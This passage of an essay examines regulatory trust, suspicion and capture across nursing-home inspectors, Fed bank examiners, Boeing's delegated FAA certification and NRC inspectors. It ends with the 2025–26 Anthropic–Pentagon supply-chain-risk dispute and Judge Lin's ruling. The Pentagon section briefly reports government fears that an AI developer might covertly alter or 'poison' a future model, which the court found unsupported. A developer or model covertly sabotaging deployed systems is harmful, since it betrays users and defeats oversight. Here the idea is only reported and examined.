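The most telling comparison comes from Makkai and Braithwaite's *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), which sorted inspection teams by their attitude to homes that broke the rules. Some teams believed in "reintegrative shaming", which means clearly disapproving of the breach while still treating the person responsible with respect. Others had a stigmatising attitude, seeing the breach as a mark of bad character. A third group believed in being tolerant and understanding.

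Compliance rose significantly after visits from reintegrative teams and fell by about as much after visits from stigmatising ones. Results for homes visited by tolerant teams were in between. Leniency therefore cannot explain the improvement, since the reintegrative teams, which openly disapproved of breaches, got better results than the tolerant teams, which made allowances for them.

The main weakness of all this research is that nobody assigned inspectors to homes at random. *Trust and Compliance* reports that inspectors acted more distrustfully towards homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care. In some homes, decline may therefore have caused the suspicion, rather than the other way round. Comparing homes with the same first score removes part of this problem, but an experienced nurse may sense that a home is declining before its score shows it. The problem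 affects the comparison of teams less, because a team brings its general attitude to every home it visits, though a team with many bad homes might become cynical.

Makkai and Braithwaite call for experiments to establish what causes what. They also warn against generalising, because these directors mostly got on well with their inspectors and agreed, on average, with 28.5 of the 31 ratings. An industry already fighting its regulator could react differently.

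### Ritualism

The researchers also watched inspections in the United States, where enforcement was much tougher and there were far more rules. They often saw what Braithwaite and colleagues call ritualism, in which people follow the approved procedures for reaching a goal but stop caring about the goal. A nursing home can have its paperwork in order, for example, while giving bad care.

A tough legal system led one American nursing home to write silly paperwork and made its inspectors timid. After an earlier round of enforcement, the home had to write goals into its residents' care plans. It chose easy ones, such as that a resident would keep food out of her purse on three days out of seven. The inspectors thought the home was shocking and should probably close, but they responded weakly because a nursing home's lawyer had recently given them a gruelling time in another case and they could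 not face going through it again.

Braithwaite and colleagues trace ritualism to a chain of distrust. Politicians who distrust the agency demand proof that it is doing its job. The agency's head demands records from the inspectors, the inspectors demand them from the home's administrator, and the administrator demands them from the nurses, who pass the record-keeping on to care assistants. Everyone in the chain can then show that they did what the person above them asked, even if no one looked after the residents properly.

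Distrust also produces more rules. American consumer groups thought vague standards let inspectors go easy on bad homes, while the industry thought they let inspectors treat homes unfairly, so both asked for more detail. By 1986 there were over 500 federal standards, and most states had at least as many of their own. Nobody could check a thousand rules in one visit, and one inspector estimated that inspectors used about 10% of the state rules repeatedly and most of the rest never.

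An inspection team in Chicago rated a nursing home as meeting every dietary standard because its dietary problems were too serious to investigate in the time available. A dietician who visited two weeks later rated many of them as not met. Lawmakers had added rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but an inspector with a thousand rules has more choice about what to cite and whether to cite anything.

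These stories come from fieldwork that included 44 American inspections, and they show how ritualism works but not how common it is. Tough enforcement and detailed rules also arrived together in the United States, so the comparison with Australia cannot separate their effects. Still, an overseer of AI developers that responds to suspicion by asking for more documents could likewise receive a complete set of risk assessments that nobody at the company had used to make a decision.

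### Friendly inspectors and captured ones

A critic could reply that inspectors who trust and praise nursing homes have been captured. Makkai and Braithwaite tested part of this idea in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), using data from Australian nursing home inspectors. They found three separate forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' particular problems in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. For example, an inspector might sympathise with a manager who could not find enough nurses and still cite the home for having too few.

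The causes differed too. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. Identification and sympathy were linked to hopes of a future job in the industry, but a previous job there predicted neither.

Neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how toughly they enforced the standards. This counts against treating an inspector's warmth as proof of capture. However, tougher inspectors were more likely to leave, so the agency could have become softer over the years even if nobody in it changed their mind.

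Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends on the situation and is not a fixed trait that people acquire from their careers. They therefore oppose restricting moves between the agency and the industry. But their finding about job hopes gives some support to a waiting period before inspectors can join the industry, which would at least address the link with future jobs. The temptation of an industry job may be stronger where the industry pays far more than the agency does.

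### The evidence that inspection works

The best evidence for firm oversight comes from California, where safety inspectors chose some workplaces at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. According to a review by the US Department of Labor, they looked at how each group changed over time.

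Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no sign that inspection cost jobs, lowered wages, reduced sales or put companies out of business. Random selection makes these results much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the nursing-home studies. The drop in injuries suggests that inspection doesn't usually provoke enough resistance to cancel out its benefits.

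But the experiment compared inspection with no inspection, so it cannot show whether a stern inspector achieves more than a friendly one, or how much of the improvement came from penalties rather than from having someone point out a hazard. Random selection may also have made the visits easier to accept, because a manager who knows the workplace was chosen at random has little reason to see the inspection as an accusation.

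Nursing homes also respond to being watched. American inspectors visit each home every nine to fifteen months, usually without warning, but managers can roughly guess when the next visit is due. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, a recent working paper, reports that effort at these homes falls after an inspection and rises as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival follows the same pattern. Making the visits unpredictable would produce as much extra effort as making them 10% more frequent. The drop in effort after inspections is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers need only trust and praise, and an overseer that relied entirely on goodwill would miss it.

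There is less evidence on punishment. American nursing homes received $204 million in federal fines in 2023, but the Rockefeller Institute (2026) finds that little is known about whether the fines deter violations. The Australian results provide little evidence about the effects of large and frequent fines, because the range of sanctions there was narrow.

### Control as a sign of distrust

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) tested in a laboratory whether control itself makes people less cooperative. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) describe the game in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player, the agent, starts with 120 units of experimental money and decides how much to give to another, the principal, who receives double that amount. Before the agent decides, the principal chooses whether to control the agent by requiring a minimum transfer.

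In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, most agents gave less when the principal controlled them by imposing a minimum than when the principal left them free. If agents were purely selfish, control would always benefit the principal, because they would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled. Many of those who reacted badly to control said that they saw the principal's decision as a sign of distrust. Agents also gave more when the rules of the game set the minimum than when a principal chose to impose the same one, so the choice to impose it seems to have reduced what they gave.

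Later researchers had trouble finding effects as large. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer repeated one version of the game and called the result an unsuccessful replication. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, reported three repetitions with 364 subjects. Their results largely conflicted with the original, and the hidden costs were mostly small. A further repetition brought the total to 476 subjects. Control made some people less generous, but usually not enough to cancel its benefits. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

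An overseer should therefore not expect a reasonable requirement to backfire merely because it is compulsory. Some people will resent it, but the overseer's gains will usually outweigh the lost goodwill.

### Firmness and presumed bad faith

Two studies of other regulators suggest when toughness does backfire. After a mining disaster in New South Wales, political pressure led the mines inspectorate to replace advice and persuasion with a much tougher policy of deterrence. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, conclude from fieldwork that the old approach could lead to regulatory capture and the new one could be equally counterproductive. The constant dealings between inspectors and mining companies depended on trust.

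In *'Trust me, I'm the taxman'*, Kristina Murphy used a survey of 2,301 Australian taxpayers whom the authorities had accused of tax avoidance. Murphy argues that threats and coercion can produce the opposite of the behaviour the authority wants, and that trust matters just as much for compliance. Because these taxpayers had already been accused, their answers are weak evidence of how taxpayers react to routine checks.

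On this evidence, firmness does not in itself provoke resistance. Injuries fell after inspections in California, nursing homes work harder when they expect a visit, and the Australian teams that disapproved of breaches did better than the tolerant ones. But firmness does seem to provoke resistance when people take it to mean that the overseer presumes they are acting in bad faith. This is consistent with the fall in compliance after visits from stigmatising teams, and with the different responses to a minimum chosen by the principal and one built into the game. The nursing-home evidence is correlational and the laboratory effects shrank on repetition, so this narrower claim is plausible but unproven, and the effect may be modest.

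This suggests a third option for the regulator that received an incident report on day twelve, besides a friendly call and a pointed demand for internal messages. It could announce in advance that every company that reports late must hand over its internal messages. The regulator would still get the evidence, and the company would have less reason to read the demand as an accusation. If the messages showed that managers had hidden the fault, the regulator would have good grounds to say so and punish them.

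## Banks and aircraft makers: inspectors who work inside the company

An overseer anxious to avoid a quarrel can make the opposite mistake and trust a company it should question. American bank regulators have run this risk for years by stationing examiners inside the banks. Anthropic compared METR, an outside evaluator, to these examiners when it gave METR's staff employee-like access in October 2026.

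When such an arrangement fails, critics usually blame capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people make this diagnosis far too easily. They compare it to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a son arguing with his father a few days before the father was killed, detectives should investigate the son, but the argument alone would not prove his guilt. Similarly, an official's move to a job in the industry is a reason to investigate, but does not by itself prove capture.

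For Carpenter and Moss, capture means that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, a critic has to:

- say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that someone could show the claim to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, and pushed effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

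Critics often skip the last step. Historians like to quote an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to take the railways' view more and more as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

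Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases. It excludes an inspector who slowly adopts a company's outlook without anyone at the company trying to cause this, although broader definitions of capture would include that inspector. *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites the stricter standard but also covers regulators who drift for reasons of their own. Carpenter and Moss also call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it completely.

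### Examiners inside the banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the largest American banking groups. Its Board in Washington leaves much of the daily work to regional Reserve Banks, including the New York Fed, which oversees several of the largest Wall Street banks. A team of examiners follows each big bank year-round. They meet its executives, request documents that the bank must provide by law, and help decide its rating. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Fed placed more examiners in the banks' own offices.

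In 2009, William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former investment banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed the approaching crisis. Beim worked with eight senior New York Fed officials and could ask anyone anything, on the understanding that the report would stay secret. A commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011, but hardly anyone noticed until ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, described it alongside a later dispute.

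Beim's team found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers who insisted on consensus weakened findings at each layer of review. Staff who managed the relationship with a bank acted as gatekeepers and protected the bank from other examiners. Some people said that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and so were slow to look for problems or follow them up. One supervisor told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused.

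According to GAO, Beim later told Congress that the New York Fed had suffered from weak capture. Beim's report doesn't prove this by Carpenter and Moss's test. Most of the faults it describes lay within the New York Fed, and an examiner who is afraid of her own manager will soften a finding even if the bank never tried to influence her. Beim attributed some of the deference to examiners' natural wish to stay on good terms with people they saw every day. He urged the New York Fed to hire experts who would ask awkward questions, even if some were disruptive.

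### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Carmen Segarra looked like the kind of examiner Beim had in mind. She was a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with regulations, and she joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011. Her boss fired her after seven months. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts.

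Many of the recordings concern a deal with Banco Santander, a Spanish bank that had to show European regulators that it held enough capital. Santander would pay Goldman about $40 million to take some of its shares in its Brazilian subsidiary, hold them for a few years and then return them. While Goldman held the shares, Santander would need less capital. Goldman told the examiners about the deal on a Friday afternoon in January 2012, and it closed that Sunday.

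Michael Silva, who led the examiners, thought the deal was "legal but shady". Before a meeting with Goldman, he told his team he wanted the bank's executives to leave confused about what the Fed thought, and to stay nervous. Segarra had found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain a "no objection" from the New York Fed. A Goldman executive replied that the clause was for Goldman's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards, one examiner worried that if they pushed too hard, Goldman might not tell them about such deals in future.

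That worry was partly reasonable. Braithwaite's coal mine managers also told tough inspectors less, and an examiner cannot ask about a deal that nobody has mentioned. But once the examiners knew about this deal, Goldman had to answer their questions.

Dudley defended the outcome at a Senate Banking Committee hearing (*Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, 2015). He said that New York Fed lawyers had judged the deal legal, that the Bank of Spain had not objected, and that the deal was public. The New York Fed had also made Goldman tell Santander that the Fed had not approved the deal. If this is right, the examiners had a respectable reason for letting the deal go ahead, because they had no good grounds to stop it.

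Segarra raised a more practical question at a team meeting. She wanted to know whether Goldman had checked the parties' backgrounds, as anti-money-laundering guidance required. The others ignored her. A team with a healthy level of suspicion would have found out. The question had a factual answer, and Goldman could hardly have taken offence at being asked about a check that the guidance set out for deals of this kind. Silva's plan to keep the executives guessing was worse than either silence or a direct order, because it encouraged them to suspect the regulator's motives without requiring them to change anything.

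Segarra lost her job over a dispute about conflicts of interest. She spent nearly seven months examining whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on them and concluded that it did not. Minutes of one meeting record a Goldman executive telling the regulators there was no single policy. Then a member of Silva's team pointed out a section on conflicts in the code of conduct on Goldman's website. Two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners told ProPublica that the code would not satisfy the Fed's guidance.

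In a tense 40-minute meeting, Silva asked Segarra to say instead that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but had to improve it dramatically. She offered to go through her evidence with anyone, and said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her finding. Silva fired her a week later, saying the New York Fed no longer trusted her not to put her own judgment above everyone else's.

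The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra only for poor performance. Her manager had warned her that colleagues found her abrasive, and in the recordings she sometimes interrupts people, including her bosses. Goldman says she was wrong about its policies and that she had applied for jobs there. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the facts did not fit the statute she sued under, without deciding who was right. Silva declined to comment, citing Segarra's appeal and the rules on confidential supervisory information, so the public has heard much more of her side.

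Robert Hockett, a law professor who had worked at the New York Fed, told the senators that he had seen nothing like capture himself, and that the New York Fed had published a mortgage plan of his that the banking industry detested. But he had not worked with examiners, and friends and colleagues at the Fed had told him several stories very similar to Segarra's.

The recordings are good evidence that managers pressed an examiner to soften a finding. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that Goldman asked them to, so capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense remains plausible but unproven. Silva may have been right about the code of conduct. The New York Fed could have tested that as Segarra proposed, by accepting her finding and overruling it in writing if the evidence was weak.

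### What the Fed changed

Dudley (2014), in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, told senators that a committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve now made the most important decisions about the largest banks, and that only three of its 16 members came from New York. Examiners compared banks more often, which made it easier to notice when one team had become too generous. They had to move to a different bank after three to five years, and they spent more time at headquarters. Their appraisals also took account of whether they spoke up. Fortune's *Federal Reserve Rethinks How it Monitors Banks, Yet Again* (2015) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Fed was recalling some teams from the banks to its own offices.

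Beim doubted that the committee would help much. He told the senators that the Fed needed more independent thinkers, and that adding people to the vetting would not provide them. He was more worried about examiners' future jobs. Very few examiners join the bank they supervised, he said, but a bright one can expect an offer from another bank and will behave accordingly. He proposed a three-year ban on examiners joining any bank.

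Two years later, the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees' Willingness to Share Their Views* (2016) found that supervision staff were still holding back. It draws on a survey of 737 of them at ten Reserve Banks. About 72% answered favourably about whether it was safe to speak, but they were less positive about sharing their views with managers and senior decision-makers. Some feared retaliation in their appraisals, and others thought nobody would act on what they said. Staff who disagreed with a decision had no formal way to tell the people making it. GAO found in 2017 that the Fed had rules about staff moving between the regulator and the industry, but did not systematically collect the employment data it needed to apply them.

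In November 2025 the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, released principles that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on processes and documentation. Fortune (2025) reports that industry groups praised the change and Bowman's predecessor criticised it. Bloomberg Tax's *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (2026) describes the Fed's review of private warnings it had already sent to banks and its plan to drop those that did not fit the new approach. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that supervisors have closed or downgraded a number of these warnings.

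Under these principles, examiners would probably pay less attention to a missing conflicts policy like the one Segarra reported. The banks approve of the change, but that does not prove they caused it. Bowman argued for it publicly, and the example of American nursing homes with a thousand rules to follow suggests her argument has some merit. The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) still directs relatively more resources to the largest and most complex banks. It will be clearer whether examiners now miss serious problems the next time a large bank gets into trouble.

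### Boeing's employees as inspectors

Bank examiners work for the regulator, but many of the people who certify American airliners work for the manufacturer. Congress lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate this work, and the FAA has done so for decades because it has far too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft.

The FAA used to appoint individual company engineers, who answered to it for their approvals. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, in which the FAA authorises the company as a whole. Certification under that system went roughly like this:

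1. Boeing described the new aircraft and proposed how it would show that each part met the rules.
2. The FAA decided which approvals to keep for itself and which to leave to Boeing.
3. Boeing chose employees to make the delegated approvals on the FAA's behalf. They stayed on Boeing's payroll and reported to Boeing managers.
4. The FAA supervised their work and issued the final certificate for the design.

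By the late 2010s, about 45 FAA officials were overseeing roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this system. The second step was especially fragile because the FAA had to rely largely on information from Boeing to judge what was risky.

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but left it dependent on a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

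A September 2020 report by the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee found that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, activated by mistake. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they complained about it.

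In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

Deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it. The officials who approved the training did so partly because they did not know the facts. Error also played a part. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that separate groups at the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the system's overall effect hard to see.

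The House committee had better evidence of capture in cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. One case concerned how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected if an engine broke apart. Boeing had pressed the FAA and the FAA had changed its position, as Carpenter and Moss's test requires. But an honest technical disagreement could look much the same from outside. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary also concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall.

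Before the crashes, healthy suspicion would have meant re-examining whatever Boeing had changed since the FAA last looked, and asking for the simulator results behind the four-second assumption. The FAA could have done both without thinking Boeing was dishonest. After the first crash, it had much stronger reasons to doubt. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

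Congress reformed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer picks for this work and assign them advisers from its own staff. The Act also prohibits managers from interfering with these employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must review critical design features before it can delegate their certification.

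Some of the pressure remains. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish these employees through their pay or layoff ranking. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who acted for the FAA to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, although the colleague thought it did not meet the standards.

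The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and renewed the company's authorisation for three years from June 2025. That September it also restored part of Boeing's power to certify that each finished MAX is safe to fly, which it had withdrawn after the crashes. Boeing and the FAA now issue these certificates in alternate weeks, for the MAX and some 787s. If Boeing's inspectors are passing aircraft that the FAA's would reject, comparing the two sets of weeks should reveal it.

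### Nuclear plants and the case for rotation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors, usually two or more, at each operating nuclear power plant in the United States. They have offices on the site and can go almost anywhere in it, but they are government employees, and the plant's owner cannot choose them or set their pay. Industry fees cover most of the NRC's budget, but the money goes to the agency. The NRC normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant.

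These protections have limits. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant while the damage was growing. NRC headquarters had considered ordering an earlier shutdown to look for cracks, but agreed to let the plant run for several more weeks. The NRC's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner the cost. In 2006 the owner agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had misled the NRC. Once again, the regulator had been both too lenient and poorly informed, and the leniency came from officials who did not work at the plant.

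There is little direct evidence that rotating inspectors prevents any of this. GAO describes the Fed's rotation of team managers as a way to get "fresh eyes" on a bank, but does not measure whether it works. The New York Fed was already trying to move examiners every few years when Segarra arrived. If the supervisor who spoke to Beim's team was right that capture can set in within three weeks, a limit of three to seven years is much too long.

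Better evidence comes from the many American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn. The schedule is fixed, so neither agency can choose the easier visits. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, which suggests that at least some of the federal examiners' extra suspicion was warranted. This finding supports regular checks by people who answer to a different boss. It is weaker evidence on whether moving examiners between banks within the same agency helps.

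## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

The Pentagon bought access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but was not responsible for deciding whether Claude was safe for the public. However, federal law lets the head of the department shut a supplier out of military systems on security grounds, a power that other customers lack. Anthropic wanted contract terms limiting what the military could do with Claude, and the Pentagon wanted to be sure that no supplier could interfere with a lawful operation.

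The dispute went to two courts, and the litigation made public emails and memos that would normally have stayed private. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out most of the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### From praise to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic says that, apart from the argument over its terms, it heard only praise from government customers for Claude's performance. The government did not dispute this.

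From March 2025, national security users had their own version of Claude, called Claude Gov, with looser terms than ordinary customers get, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and strike a target without a person deciding. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce these two bans, which existed only in the contract.

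In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

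On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, and whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

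Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" in a social media post and ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then posted that Anthropic had shown "arrogance and betrayal". He told the Pentagon to designate the company and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon would go on using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

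Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. Anthropic received a letter the next day but states in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026) that it received the determination itself on March 19.

### The Pentagon's memo on Anthropic's motives

The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2. He wrote that the risk had grown in stages, from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat. By his account, it rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then when it asked for a role in approving operations, then when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and finally when its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

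Michael's second stage, the approval role, refers to a meeting on December 4. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception to one of the bans. Michael saw this as the company claiming a veto in the middle of a battle. Anthropic may have meant it as a way to lift a ban when there was a good reason. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say over operations beyond its usage terms. Whatever the motive, the offer was a poor one, because a commander may not have time to call a supplier and the supplier could refuse.

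The question about an operation is even more ambiguous. An unnamed Anthropic executive had said something about it to a software company that supports the Pentagon's operations. Michael understood the executive to be questioning whether the use of Claude was proper, but the Pentagon's file does not show whether the concern was about morality, the law or Claude's ability to do the task. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. That answer should have settled what Anthropic thought of this operation, but a commander still could not know from it what the company would say about the next one.

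Michael complained that Anthropic was exploiting good-faith talks for publicity. In January, Amodei had published an essay that called for firm limits on governments' use of AI and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He discussed the same subject with the *New York Times* in February. An official who was negotiating with him about surveillance could easily have taken this personally. But Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon was also talking to the public. Hegseth's January order included the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism", and news reports quoted him as saying that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise".

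Government lawyers later added a fourth piece of evidence, a memo Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff on February 27. He wrote it hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties, as Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "just straight up lies". The news site The Information published the memo on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Nothing suggests officials had seen it before then, so it cannot explain their decision. It is also weak evidence of what Anthropic was like beforehand, because many chief executives would write something angry on the day the president denounced their company.

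Michael was still negotiating on the morning of March 4, two days after calling Anthropic a hostile party. He sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He may not have believed his memo, or he may have believed that a signed contract would remove the danger. But the government later told Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, and a deal would not have removed that risk.

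Michael was also badly placed to judge Anthropic's motives, because he had spent three months arguing with its chief executive. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess supply chain risks. Michael said that a reorganisation had given his office this job for AI, but Lin found no sign that anyone had changed the regulation.

### What Anthropic assumed about the Pentagon

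In its private emails, Anthropic attributed little hostility to the Pentagon. Part of its stated worry about surveillance was that Claude might accidentally collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In January Amodei wrote that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running its operations.

Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" implies that the law and the Pentagon's own judgment are not enough. In February a Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. Anthropic could then suspect the Pentagon's motives for insisting on a right it said it did not plan to use, and the Pentagon could suspect Anthropic's motives for not taking its word. Both positions have innocent explanations, since Hegseth wanted the same clause from every supplier and a spokesman's assurance does not bind the next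 administration.

Amodei's staff memo went much further than the emails. He told employees that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its two bans. He had some grounds for a political explanation, since Trump had called Anthropic a radical left company that same day and officials had earlier accused it of trying to capture its regulators. His accusation of lying was harder to justify, because the court file does not show that OpenAI's safeguards were empty or that officials knew they were. Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon as a customer while OpenAI was winning it, which gave Amodei a strong motive to judge his rival's deal harshly.

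### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the two laws behind the designation send disputes to different courts. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in her court.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government may not punish a company for criticising it, though it may stop buying from that company. Lin pointed to the language of the posts and of Michael's memo, and to the timing of the posts, which came the day after Amodei's statement. She also pointed to the scale of the response, because a concern about sabotage of military systems did not require banning Claude from agencies that play no part in national security.

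The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without public comment. Lin was not persuaded, because the bans had been in force for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company. She also found no mention of a supply chain risk in the file from before the dispute became public.

She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. The company could then have corrected a basic technical mistake in Michael's warning that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

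In a March 17 court declaration, Michael repeated the warning about a shutdown, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides whether to install future versions. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

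Section 3252, the law in Lin's case, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress had covert acts in mind, which are quite different from a supplier openly refusing a contract term and explaining why. The law also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but the file contained only unsupported statements that none were available. The government admitted that Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic had no legal basis.

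More than 100 worried business clients contacted Anthropic about the measures, which the company estimated could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight, because the growth came after she had blocked the measures.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose any AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

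Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case, made the main argument against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that courts should be able to review national security claims, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon not to rely on Claude, but it does not show that Anthropic might commit sabotage, and it cannot justify a boycott by every company that sells to the military. The government argued more narrowly that cancelling its own contracts would not keep Claude out of its contractors' work. Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules seem to deal with it.

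### The appeals court's ruling

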